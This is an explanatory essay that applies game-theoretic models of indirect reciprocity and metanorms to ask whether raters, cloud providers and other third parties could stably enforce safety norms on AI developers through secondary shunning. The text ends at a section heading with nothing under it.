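# Can reputation systems with secondary shunning stably enforce AI safety norms?

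## What secondary shunning is and who could apply it to AI developers

Secondary shunning enforces a norm by lowering the standing of people who deal with a violator, even if they have broken no norm themselves. Merchants' associations have used it against members who default on their debts, and states use it in secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for trading with a sanctioned country. In artificial intelligence (AI), it might hold developers to safety norms without a central enforcer. A safety norm is a shared expectation about how developers should limit risk, such as testing a model before release or pausing at a danger threshold. Such a system would be hard to sustain because companies would have to keep shunning violators when it costs them money, when some ratings are wrong, and when a violator offers them a good deal to ignore the violation.

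Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous abilities, then releases one untested to beat a competitor. A nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety lowers the developer's grade from good to bad. The cloud provider that rents computers to the developer keeps doing so because the contract is worth billions of dollars. A bank that rents computers from the same provider has no dealings with the developer, but it now has to decide whether to keep buying from a company that still supplies the developer.

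The nonprofit is the rater, meaning a party that assigns and publishes ratings of developers or of the parties around them. The cloud provider is a dealer, meaning a third party that can supply, fund, insure, work for or buy from a developer, and so can shun it. If the provider had cut off the developer because of the bad grade, that would have been primary shunning. It is secondary shunning if the bank leaves the provider because it kept the developer as a customer, or if the nonprofit lowers the provider's grade for the same reason.

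The provider has broken no safety norm, but it is a second-order free rider because it benefits from whatever safety the norm produces and leaves others the burden of punishing the developer. Secondary shunning penalizes that choice. But the bank can free-ride too, since moving its systems to another provider would be slow and expensive. If it stays, someone else would have to shun the bank.

### The dealers around an AI developer

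A large developer depends on chip suppliers, cloud providers, investors, insurers, business customers, staff and governments. These groups differ a good deal in what they could withhold and how easily the developer could replace it.

Chip suppliers could refuse to sell the specialized processors that train and run large models, or move a buyer to the back of the queue. Nvidia is the most important of these suppliers. Google gets around three quarters of its computing power from chips of its own design, according to *Who owns the world's compute?* by the research group Epoch AI, while the other very large cloud and internet companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Most developers do not buy the chips themselves, so Nvidia would usually have to put pressure on the cloud company in between. That would be expensive, because four or five customers have brought in about half of Nvidia's data center revenue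 since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and dropping one of them would on average cost Nvidia a tenth or more of that revenue.

Cloud providers come closest to a chokepoint. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

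A cloud provider could withhold computing power from a developer. It could also withhold a sales channel, because the big clouds offer developers' models to their own customers. McEachran (2026) reported in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers. A provider may be able to leave a long contract early. For example, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for the use of part of its data centers, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026).

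Cloud providers have many customers besides the leading developers, who probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's estimate. A provider could therefore survive losing one developer, and many customers could apply secondary shunning by threatening to leave a provider that kept serving a violator.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) already proposed that compute providers, such as cloud companies, help regulators as securers, record keepers, verifiers and, in some cases, enforcers. The proposal was meant to complement regulation of developers, so providers would act with a regulator's backing. Under secondary shunning, a provider would instead act to protect its own rating.

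Some developers depend much less on outside providers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own enormous amounts of computing power, although Epoch AI notes that Meta has also signed deals to rent capacity from Google and CoreWeave. xAI owned most of its computing power even before SpaceX acquired the company. To put real pressure on such a developer, shunning would have to reach the parent company, which has other sources of income. Google also supplies Anthropic, owns shares in it and competes with it, so if Google refused to serve Anthropic, a rater would struggle to tell whether Google was enforcing a norm or hurting a rival.

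Investors could refuse to provide new money, which AI developers need in large amounts. When Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, it raised about $81 billion, against some $895 billion of commitments to buy computing power, according to the analyst Nick Patience. But the biggest investors are often suppliers as well. The Information (2025) reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Nvidia were investing in Anthropic, which would in turn spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. An investor that is also a supplier would lose on both its shares and its sales if it shunned the company. Not every investor could use a vote instead, because Anthropic has a class of shares that generally carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists strategic business partners as the main holders of those shares.

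Insurers could refuse cover or charge more for it, but this works only for risks that somebody is willing to insure. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers therefore have the least leverage over the worst harms, because they cannot threaten to withdraw cover they never offered.

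Business customers could withhold revenue, though few would have much effect alone. According to McEachran, Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10%. In 2025, two customers had each supplied 12%. As a developer's customer base broadens, more customers have to act together to cause a significant loss.

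Staff could resign, and recruits could decline to join. Skilled researchers have been hard to replace, but this may be changing. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research.

Governments could withhold contracts and access to public institutions. A government that only declines to buy is acting like any other customer, but if it orders others to stay away, it becomes a central enforcer, which secondary shunning is supposed to make unnecessary. These roles can be hard to separate. In 2026, for example, the US Department of War labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company warned that customers might delay or drop purchases.

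### The donation game and four ways to judge

Theorists usually start studying shunning with the donation game, which is much simpler than the real world. One player, the donor, can incur a cost *c* to give another player, the recipient, a benefit *b*, where *b* > *c* > 0. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything.

*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) uses *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 in its simulations. With these values, two players who help each other once gain 2 each, and if both refuse, they get nothing. But the donor saves 1 by refusing, whatever the other player does, so a selfish donor refuses in a single game between strangers.

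Ratings can change this when people play many games with changing partners. A donor who helps today may get help tomorrow from someone who heard about it. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity, meaning cooperation that lasts because people base how they treat someone on how that person has treated others. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) splits such a social norm into two parts. The action rule determines whom donors help, for instance "help the good and refuse the bad." The assessment rule determines a donor's new rating, based on what the donor did and the rating of the party it helped or refused.

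A developer that tests its model before release fits the donor's role well, since it gives up *c* in money and time and everyone else gains *b* in reduced risk. A cloud provider also decides whether to give somebody something valuable, but it fits less well because it profits from doing so. A donor in the donation game saves *c* by refusing a bad party, while a cloud provider that refuses a bad customer loses the sale. Lessons from the model therefore apply to cloud providers only if they still hold when punishment costs the punisher money.

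The simplest assessment rules that can express secondary shunning depend on the donor's action and the recipient's rating. They cover four situations: helping a good party, refusing a good party, helping a bad party and refusing a bad party. The donor can be rated good or bad in each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Like much of the literature, *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022) focuses on four of these. All four rate a donor good for helping a good party and bad for refusing one. They differ only in how they rate donors who help or refuse bad parties, as Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*.

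| Assessment rule | Rating for helping a bad party | Rating for refusing a bad party | The cloud provider's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | Must drop the developer to stay good |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | Stays good either way |
| Scoring | Good | Bad | Must keep serving the developer to stay good |
| Shunning norm | Bad | Bad | Becomes bad either way |

A rule includes secondary shunning if it gives the verdict "bad" in the column on helping a bad party. Stern Judging and the Shunning norm both do. The Shunning norm's name is misleading here, because under this rule a provider that meets a badly rated developer loses its good rating whatever it does, so it has no reason to cut the developer off. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) describes the Shunning norm as the most intolerant of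 the four rules and Simple Standing as the most generous. Under Stern Judging, a donor always has exactly one way to stay good. A supporter of secondary shunning in AI would presumably want this rule, because it gives a provider a bad rating for serving a violator and a good rating for leaving one.

Raters could also apply the penalty by degrees. Kawakatsu and colleagues describe each rule by the probability of a good rating after helping a bad party and the probability of a good rating after refusing one. Stern Judging is (0, 1), and Simple Standing is (1, 1). Lowering the first probability from 1 to 0 moves the rule from tolerating a provider that serves a violator to full secondary shunning. At 0.5, the provider would keep its good rating half the time, perhaps because the rater investigates only some contracts.

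Stern Judging does not confine the penalty to the provider. Once the provider has a bad rating, the bank is dealing with a bad party, and the same verdicts apply to the bank. To stop the penalty after one step, a designer would have to add a limit, for example by rating cloud companies but not their customers. The limit would spare the bank, but it would also remove the bank's reputational reason to pressure the provider.

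### What stability requires

For the system to be stable, no one should gain by deviating from it, errors should not make it collapse, and no coalition should be able to gain by subverting it.

Biologists and game theorists call a rule evolutionarily stable if, once everyone follows it, any rare deviator ends up worse off. Glynatsi and colleagues express this as a strict Nash equilibrium, in which a tiny minority that behaves differently earns strictly less than the majority. In the AI case, this has to be true of everyone in the chain. The developer must lose by skipping its tests, the provider by serving that developer, and the bank by staying with the provider. Each must therefore save less today by deviating than a good rating is worth to it later. If this condition fails for the provider, the developer has little to fear, however strict the rater is.

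Two kinds of error can give a well-meaning party a bad rating. A donor may intend to help and fail, as when an outage at a cloud provider looks like a refusal to serve, or a rater may misjudge an action that it saw correctly. Kawakatsu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both set each error rate at 2% in their models. At that rate, a donor who tries to help a good party gets a good rating about 96% of the time (0.98 × 0.98, plus a small amount for cases in which two errors cancel out). The other 4% of cases matter more under secondary shunning, because one wrong mark against a developer can lead to further marks against everyone who keeps dealing with it.

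How far an error spreads also depends on who shares the ratings. Under public assessment, everyone uses the same rating of each party, so everyone shares any mistake in it. Under private assessment, each observer keeps its own ratings. A bank that still considers the developer good may then see a provider's justified refusal as an unprovoked attack and lower its rating of the provider. Kawakatsu and colleagues also model an intermediate case, in which members of a group agree with each other but may disagree with other groups. American and Chinese companies might form two such groups.

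A strict Nash equilibrium protects only against parties who deviate separately, so coalitions can still undermine it. The largest cloud providers might all agree to keep serving a violator, leaving the bank with no better provider to switch to. A developer might also pay the rater for a good grade. Many models exclude this kind of bribery. In the public-assessment model of Glynatsi and colleagues, for example, deviators can change what they do but not how others judge them.

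Members of a community can also collude by staying silent. Ostracism relies on innocent members telling each other who is guilty, but Ali and Miller (2016) point out in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* that a victim may prefer to cheat in turn and keep quiet about what happened. Participants in an online debate, *Association taxes are collusion subsidies*, disagreed about whether penalties for association would strengthen or weaken that temptation. One side expected people to report small wrongs more often if spending time with someone did not count as endorsing them. A critic replied that people rarely blame an associate who blows the whistle, so guilt by association gives everyone a reason to report first. A cloud provider that discovered an AI developer had broken a safety promise could protect its own rating by speaking up early, or protect its contract by saying nothing.

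## When a good reputation is worth keeping

A cloud provider gains by dropping a profitable customer to protect its own rating only if the rating is worth more to it than the customer. Glynatsi and colleagues define the value of a good rating, Δ*v* ("delta v"), as how much more a party can expect to earn in the long run with a good rating than with a bad one. They derive Δ*v* for a large family of rules and use it to determine exactly which rules are evolutionarily stable. They assume public assessment, so raters never disagree.

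### What a good rating is worth

In their model, a very large population plays the donation game for many rounds. In each round, a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient, and only donors get a new rating. Theorists call an assessment rule second-order if the new rating depends on the donor's action and the recipient's rating, but not on the donor's previous rating. Stern Judging and Simple Standing are second-order.

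Suppose everyone helps good recipients and refuses bad ones. Now compare two players who differ only in their ratings. Half the time, they are recipients in the next round. The good player then receives *b* and the bad player receives nothing, and since both keep their ratings, the good player's advantage continues. The other half of the time, they are donors. They face the same choice, act the same way and get new ratings by the same rule, so the advantage disappears. The value of a good rating is therefore

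Δ*v* = ½(*b* + Δ*v*) + ½ × 0,

which gives Δ*v* = *b*. Kim and Murase (2025) explain this in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*: on average, a rating lasts for one turn as a recipient, so a good rating is worth one act of help.

A rating is worth more if it is "sticky," meaning that a donor's old rating affects its new one. Theorists call rules that allow this third-order. In general,

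Δ*v* = (extra benefit − extra cost) / (1 − *s*).

The extra benefit is how much more a good player receives than a bad player in a turn as recipient, and the extra cost is how much more it gives up in a turn as donor. The stickiness *s* is the probability that a good donor will have a good rating after its next turn, minus the same probability for a bad donor. Under second-order rules *s* is 0. If *s* were 0.5 and the other terms stayed the same, a good rating would be worth 2*b*, because a player who lost it would on average miss two acts of help before the effect of the loss wore off.

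One sticky rule is Staying, which Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*. Under this rule, a donor keeps its rating whatever it does to a bad party. The effect on Δ*v* is small when most parties are good, because donors then rarely meet a bad one. If raters make mistakes 5% of the time and there are no other errors, the formula gives a Δ*v* of only about 1.05*b*.

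### The stability condition

Helping costs *c* now and changes the donor's chance of a good rating. Theorem 1 of Glynatsi and colleagues compares the two. Where a norm tells donors to help, it is stable only if

(chance of a good rating after helping − chance of a good rating after refusing) × Δ*v* > *c*.

Where the norm requires donors to refuse, the left side must be smaller than *c*. A norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if the applicable inequality holds for all four pairings of a good or bad donor with a good or bad recipient.

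Suppose *b* = 3, *c* = 1, and the rater assigns the wrong rating 5% of the time. Under Stern Judging, a donor facing a good recipient gets a good rating with probability 0.95 if it helps and 0.05 if it refuses. Helping therefore raises the chance of a good rating by 0.90, which is worth an expected 0.90 × 3 = 2.7 in future benefits, well above the cost of 1. If the recipient is bad, helping lowers that chance by 0.90 and still costs 1, so the donor refuses.

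The theorem also helps to show how often a rater has to check companies' decisions. A small nonprofit might be able to examine only a quarter of them. Kim and Murase show that this does not weaken the system, as long as unexamined companies keep their old ratings. Each decision is then only a quarter as likely to affect a rating, but each rating lasts four times as long, and the two effects cancel.

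In *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, Nakamura and Masuda (2011) found that a good reputation is worth keeping only if the probability that others know it exceeds *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a cloud provider would have to know a developer's rating more than a third of the time. A safety rater with little money might therefore do better to keep old grades prominent than to issue new ones more often.

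### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for stable cooperative norms by checking every candidate of a certain complexity. An assessment rule that considers the donor's rating, the recipient's rating and the donor's action has eight cases to judge, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Pairing each with one of 16 possible action rules gives 4,096 combinations. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* reports that only eight of these sustained cooperation and resisted every rare alternative. Under these "leading eight," players earned close to the maximum of *b* − *c* per game despite occasional errors, even when *b* was only slightly greater than *c*.

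The eight norms share four principles. A good party that helps another good party stays good. Anyone who refuses to help a good party becomes bad. A good party can refuse to help a bad one and stay good. A bad party can become good again by helping a good one. For AI, this last principle would let a developer that had skipped its safety tests regain its good reputation by testing its next model.

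The norms differ only in how they rate three other actions:

| Norm | Good donor helps a bad party | Bad donor helps a bad party | Bad donor refuses a bad party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Consistent Standing | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Staying | Good | Bad | Bad |
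| Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Only four of the eight norms (Consistent Standing, L5, Stern Judging and Judging) give a good party a bad rating for helping a bad one, so stable cooperation in the donation game does not require secondary shunning. It is enough that good parties can refuse to help bad ones without losing their good rating.

Glynatsi and colleagues also identify sixteen more forgiving norms, under which a bad player becomes good again even if it refuses to help a good one. These norms are stable only if *b* is more than twice *c*. A bad player misses one benefit but saves the cost of helping, so a good rating is worth only *b* − *c*, which has to exceed *c*. A rater that let bad grades expire without requiring the developer to start testing would be forgiving in much the same way.

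The simplest system, Scoring (also called image scoring), is not among the leading eight. Theorem 1 shows why it fails. Scoring ignores the recipient's rating, so the reward for helping is the same whether the recipient is good or bad. It therefore cannot be greater than *c* for good recipients and smaller than *c* for bad ones. In the example above, helping a bad party would also bring an expected 2.7, which is more than *c* = 1. Donors would do better to help everyone, and once everyone helps unconditionally, a violator loses nothing. Nakamura and Masuda note that unconditional helpers invade a population of donors who discriminate.

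A rater could remove this incentive by letting donors keep a good rating after a certain share of refusals, about 63% with the same numbers. Under this rule, which theorists call Generous Scoring, everyone earns the same whatever they do, so donors have no reason either to abandon the norm or to keep it.

Some evidence favors Stern Judging over the other norms. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), who named the rule in *Stern-Judging*, simulated 64 tribes of 64 people, each tribe with its own norm. People copied the strategies of successful neighbors, and when two tribes were in conflict, the loser's norm moved toward the winner's. Stern Judging became the dominant norm under every kind of conflict they tried. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity and to how anyone can regain a good rating in a single move. But these were contests between whole groups, and the AI industry does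 not have dozens of separate communities in which better norms could displace worse ones.

### How many violations can pass unnoticed

So far the only errors have been mistaken ratings. Glynatsi and colleagues add two others and find that Stern Judging is stable if and only if

*b*/*c* > 1 / ((1 − ε)(1 − μₑ)(1 − 2μ)).

The assessment error μ is the probability of a mistaken rating, and the implementation error μₑ is the probability that a donor tries to help but fails. The perception error ε is the probability that a refusal looks like help. For AI developers, ε is the share of violations that pass as compliance, such as when a company publishes a convincing report of tests it never ran properly.

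With μ = 0.05 and μₑ = 0.02, the benefit must be at least 1.13 times the cost if raters catch every violation. The minimum rises to about 1.62 if 30% of violations pass as compliance (ε = 0.3), about 2.83 if 60% pass, and above 11 if 90% pass.

These numbers reflect how much complying improves a developer's chance of a good rating. At ε = 0.3, a developer that tries to comply gets a good rating about 94% of the time, and a violator gets one 32% of the time. At ε = 0.6, the violator gets one 59% of the time. Complying then improves a developer's chance by only 35 percentage points, so a good rating has to be worth almost three times what the tests cost for compliance to be worthwhile.

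With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, Stern Judging would remain stable until about 62% of violations went unnoticed. So raters don't need to be especially good at catching violations if safety measures are cheap compared with the value of a good rating. If the measures are expensive, even fairly good raters may miss too many violations for Stern Judging to remain stable.

The formula leaves out the opposite mistake, in which help looks like refusal. This matters for secondary shunning because a cloud provider could announce that it had dropped a developer and then keep supplying it through a reseller. Glynatsi and colleagues mention that researchers could analyze other perception errors in the same way, but their threshold accounts only for refusals that look like help.

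Simple Standing has the same threshold as Stern Judging, although it lets donors help bad parties without penalty. However, when Glynatsi and colleagues set all three error rates at 10% and compared each norm with all 15 alternative action rules, the average deviator fell further behind under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing. Of the leading eight norms, Staying remained stable over the widest range of errors.

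Secondary shunning seems to add little in these results because a donor in the donation game saves money by refusing to help. Suppose instead that a cloud provider makes a profit of 2 by serving a badly rated developer, and that a good rating is still worth 3 to it. Under Simple Standing, its rating does not depend on whether it serves the developer, so it takes the profit. Under Stern Judging with a 5% assessment error, serving the developer lowers the expected value of its reputation by 2.7, so it refuses. At a profit of 3, it would serve the developer even under Stern Judging. Glynatsi and colleagues find the same kind of condition when they let donors pay to punish. The increase in the donor's chance of a good rating, times Δ*v*, has to exceed the cost of punishing. Secondary shunning is thus necessary once dealing with violators is profitable, but it can't deter a company whose profit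 from them exceeds what a good rating is worth to it.

### Why nobody may start

Universal defection is also evolutionarily stable. When nobody helps anybody, a good rating brings no benefit, so Δ*v* = 0. A lone cooperator would lower its own payoff by *c* and gain nothing, whatever the assessment rule. Theorem 1 therefore holds in all four situations.

An accurate rating of AI developers could be useless for the same reason. A developer that tested thoroughly would pay for the tests and get a good grade that no supplier or customer cared about. And a supplier that refused badly rated developers would lose business without gaining any standing that mattered.

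If only a share *q* of dealers act on ratings, the argument that gave Δ*v* = *b* now gives Δ*v* = *qb*. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and the error rates above, a rough calculation suggests that about 54% of dealers would have to act on ratings if 30% of violations passed unnoticed, and about 94% if 60% did. A few large buyers acting together, or a government that considers safety grades when it awards contracts, might get such a system started. Glynatsi and colleagues do not model this transition, because they study only norms that everyone already follows.

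### Patience and public records

Economists studied this problem before biologists did. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) asked how self-interested people could sustain cooperation when they keep changing partners, so a victim may never be able to retaliate. He found two ways, both of which require people to care enough about the future.

The first works even if people know only what has happened to them personally. Everyone cooperates until they see someone cheat, and from then on they cheat every partner they meet. Pei (2023) explains this "contagion" in the lecture notes *Lecture 16*. Someone patient enough would prefer not to start cheating. A cheater gains once, but the victim then cheats others, who cheat others in turn, until the cheating comes back to the person who started it.

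Under contagion, a single defection, even an accidental one, eventually ends cooperation for everyone. The economist Glenn Ellison found that occasional general amnesties can prevent this when errors are rare. But the survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a more serious problem. If each person has even a small fixed chance of being someone who always cheats, cooperation among anonymous strangers almost disappears when the population is large enough. An AI industry without public ratings could not rely on companies punishing whoever they happened to deal with next.

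Kandori's second way is to give each person a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a license, and update it by a fixed rule. With these labels, a sufficiently patient community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members. Wolitzky sketches a version that closely resembles secondary shunning. Good parties cooperate with each other and punish bad ones, and a good party that fails to punish a bad one permanently loses its good label. The threat works if the parties care enough about the future, even in games where punishers lose a lot by punishing. Pacheco and colleagues point out that a simplified form of Kandori's norm is the same as Stern Judging.

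When ratings are less accurate, people need a longer expected future to make cooperation worthwhile. Glynatsi and colleagues do not discount the future, but we can add a probability *w* that another round follows the current one. The value of a good rating at the start of a round then falls from *b* to *b*/(2 − *w*), and a donor has only a probability *w* of reaching the round in which it can start to benefit. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and perfect ratings, cooperation is worthwhile only if *w* is above 0.5. With the error rates above and 30% of violations passing as compliance, *w* must be above about 0.70.

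### Where the AI industry differs

These models usually assume a very large population. According to *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, which norms work best in small groups remains an open question. The AI industry has only a few leading developers and a handful of large cloud companies. This may help, since companies that deal with each other often can retaliate directly and rely less on ratings. Wolitzky notes that patient players can sustain cooperation in pairs if each pair meets often enough. But in a small population, one large company could undermine the whole system by refusing to take part.

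In the donation game, every refusal deprives the recipient of the same benefit, *b*. But a developer would lose far more if Amazon stopped serving it than if a small software company did, so which dealers act on ratings may matter more than what share of them do.

The assumption that everyone alternates between the same two roles is even less realistic. The result Δ*v* = *b* depends on players being recipients half the time. For a player who is a recipient in a share *r* of rounds, the same reasoning gives Δ*v* = *rb*/(1 − *r*). A developer needs computing power, money and customers all the time but releases a major model only occasionally. If *r* is 0.9 for the developer, a good rating is worth 9*b* to it. A chip supplier that can sell every chip it makes needs much less from others. If *r* is 0.2 for the supplier, a good rating is worth only a quarter of *b* to it. Ratings might therefore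 influence developers strongly but have little influence on the suppliers whose cooperation secondary shunning requires.

Differences in role also make contagion less likely to work. Pei considers buyers who choose whether to trust sellers. A buyer who gets a bad product from one seller has no reason to stop trusting the others, because they are probably still honest and refusing them would only lose the buyer a good deal. A public rating avoids this problem because buyers can see which seller to refuse.

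Finally, all these results depend on a good rating being useful in the future. If everyone knew which round was the last, nobody would have a reason to protect a rating in that round, or then in the round before it, and cooperation would unravel back to the start. A developer might see its next release as the last round if it was close to bankruptcy, or if it expected its next model to put it so far ahead that it no longer needed its suppliers' goodwill. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and 30% of violations passing unnoticed, a developer that thought each round had a one-in-three chance of being the last would do better to skip the tests.

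## Why third parties keep dealing with violators, and what stops them

A good rating has value only if companies treat badly rated parties worse, for example by refusing to deal with them. Each refusal helps everyone who wants the safety norm to hold, but the company that refuses bears the cost alone. *The Evolution of Norms* presents this as the puzzle of why A should punish B for what B did to C.

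Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain why punishment is hard to sustain even where most people keep the norm. If people copy whoever does best, second-order free riders, who keep the norm but don't punish violators, gradually replace the punishers because they enjoy the same benefits while giving up less. Violators return once too few punishers are left.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986 with two games, which Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. In the norms game, each of 20 agents gets one chance per round to break a norm. An agent that breaks it gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 loses 1. The agent knows in advance the chance *S* that any given agent will notice, which the program draws at random between 0 and 1. An agent that notices can punish the violator, in which case the violator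 loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It breaks the norm whenever *S* is lower than its boldness, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a violation it notices. After every four rounds, agents with especially high scores leave two copies of themselves, those with especially low scores leave none, and a few traits change at random.

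Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations. The results were mixed, but he concluded that the norm would eventually collapse. In his explanation, quoted in *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* (Sobkowicz, 2003), boldness fell at first because many agents were vengeful. Vengefulness then fell because punishing lowered the punisher's own score and brought no direct benefit. Once few agents punished, boldness rose again and the norm collapsed. Galan and Izquierdo ran the game 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed.

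In the second game, Axelrod added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. Agents could also punish anyone who noticed a violation and let it pass, which again reduced the target's payoff by 9 and the punisher's by 2. This time the norm became established in all five runs. In the AI example, the developer is the violator, the cloud provider that keeps serving it is the witness who lets the violation pass, and the bank that leaves the provider enforces the metanorm.

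Axelrod's five short runs of the metanorms game misleadingly suggested that the norm would last. When Galan and Izquierdo ran the game 1,000 times, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed over a million generations.

The norm's success caused the trouble. When everyone punishes, an agent gains from breaking the norm only if *S* is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. The only violations left are ones that hardly any agents see, and hardly any notice when a witness ignores them. By a rough calculation, a witness that stays silent loses about 162*S*, because an average of 18*S* other agents notice and each takes 9 from it. It loses 2 by punishing, so it does better to stay silent whenever *S* is below about 1.2%. As more witnesses stay silent, the penalty for silence shrinks further, and agents become bolder.

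Vengefulness can also decline by chance. During a long period without violations, it doesn't affect anyone's score, so it can drift to a low level before the next violation. Similarly, after several years without a violation in the AI industry, cloud providers might stop writing safety exit clauses into their contracts, and nobody would notice until a developer broke the norm.

Surprisingly, when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from a violation from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs. Agents broke it a little more often, which exposed the witnesses who failed to punish violations and kept the others punishing them.

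Axelrod's penalties were also extreme. In a single round, an agent could gain 3 from a violation, lose up to 171 in punishment for it, and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the cost and the penalty of metapunishment by ten, the norm quickly collapsed. They consider the smaller numbers more realistic, because people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but rarely at those who let it pass. A cloud provider's customers might be similarly mild toward a provider that did nothing worse than keep a violator as a customer.

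Axelrod also gave each agent a single level of vengefulness, so an agent that punished violators automatically punished non-punishers as well. Sobkowicz let the willingness to punish violators and the willingness to punish non-punishers evolve separately. In large populations where everyone could observe everyone else, the second fell to zero in every simulation, because punishing non-punishers hurt the punisher and agents faced no penalty for not doing it. Enforcement could still survive if the penalty for failing to punish exceeded the loss from punishing, since a single agent who punished non-punishers could reach the whole population. A public rater has a similar reach, although its bad grades hurt a provider only if customers act on them.

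Metanorms can support bad norms as well as good ones. Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that people can stabilize any behavior by punishing both those who deviate from it and those who fail to punish deviators. AI companies could use the same threat to enforce silence about accidents, or to isolate a laboratory that published embarrassing test results about a partner's model.

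Violators can also punish those who keep the norm. Szolnoki and Perc (2017) simulated this in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, using a grid where each player interacts with a few fixed neighbors. When cooperation brought only modest benefits, cooperators who punished could not survive against defectors who punished them back. But when the simulation also included defectors who did not punish, they sometimes formed a thin layer around groups of cooperators and shielded them from the punishing defectors. The cooperators could then take over the whole grid.

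A violator's allies may also have a free-rider problem, since each would prefer that another ally retaliate against those who shun the violator. But this protected shunners only because players had few, stable connections. Large AI companies share many suppliers and customers, so a company that shuns a violator can't rely on the same protection.

### When refusing saves money

Metanorms are meant to solve the problem by adding a second penalty. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) suggest in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* that the first penalty may be enough if it saves the punisher money.

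In the first stage of their model, each of *n* group members decides whether to contribute *C* to a project that benefits the others. In the second, the group plays a mutual aid game. In each period one member needs help, and every other member can give them a benefit *b* by giving up *c*. Another period follows with probability *w*. Anyone who did not contribute to the project has a bad reputation for life. A contributor who fails to help a member with a good reputation also loses their good reputation, but can regain it by helping later.

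The model has three types of player. Defectors never contribute or help. Cooperators contribute and try to help everyone. Shunners contribute and try to help only members with a good reputation. When Cooperators or Shunners try to help, they fail by accident with probability *e*.

A population of Shunners can resist rare Defectors if

((*n* − 1)/*n*) × ((1 − *e*)/(1 − *w*)) × (*b* − *c*) × (1 − *we*) > *C*.

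The left side is the long-term value of mutual aid, which Defectors lose. In one of the paper's examples (*n* = 100, *w* = 0.95, *e* = 0.05, *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *C* = 5), a Defector saves 5 and loses about 17.9.

Shunners can also resist Cooperators, who are the second-order free riders. When someone temporarily loses a good reputation by accident, Cooperators bear the cost *c* of helping them and Shunners do not. Shunners therefore resist Cooperators if *wec* > 0, which is true as long as accidents happen and help is costly. In models of costly punishment, accidents instead put punishers at a disadvantage, because punishing people for them is costly.

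Shunners practice only primary shunning. They refuse to help bad members, but do not lower the reputation of a Cooperator who does. The Cooperator loses only the money spent on helping.

Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that Panchanathan and Boyd's model left out people who accept aid in the second stage without giving any. He showed in a simplified version of the model that cooperation breaks down once such people enter. But under the original rules, these people would lose their good reputation the first time they refused to help a member in good standing. The objection is therefore strongest where nobody tracks people's behavior in the second stage.

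Panchanathan and Boyd acknowledge two limits. The stability condition does not depend on the project's benefit, so exclusion can enforce a harmful project as easily as a useful one. Shunners also cannot invade a population of Reciprocators, who practice mutual aid but ignore the project. A few Shunners would refuse to help Reciprocators for not contributing, and the Reciprocators would treat the refusal as unprovoked and stop helping the Shunners.

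The first cloud provider to drop a developer over safety could have the same problem if its customers judged it only on reliability, because they would see a provider that abandons its customers. However, Panchanathan and Boyd find that Shunners can take over from a starting share of less than half when the project benefits the group and the stability condition holds.

### When refusing costs money

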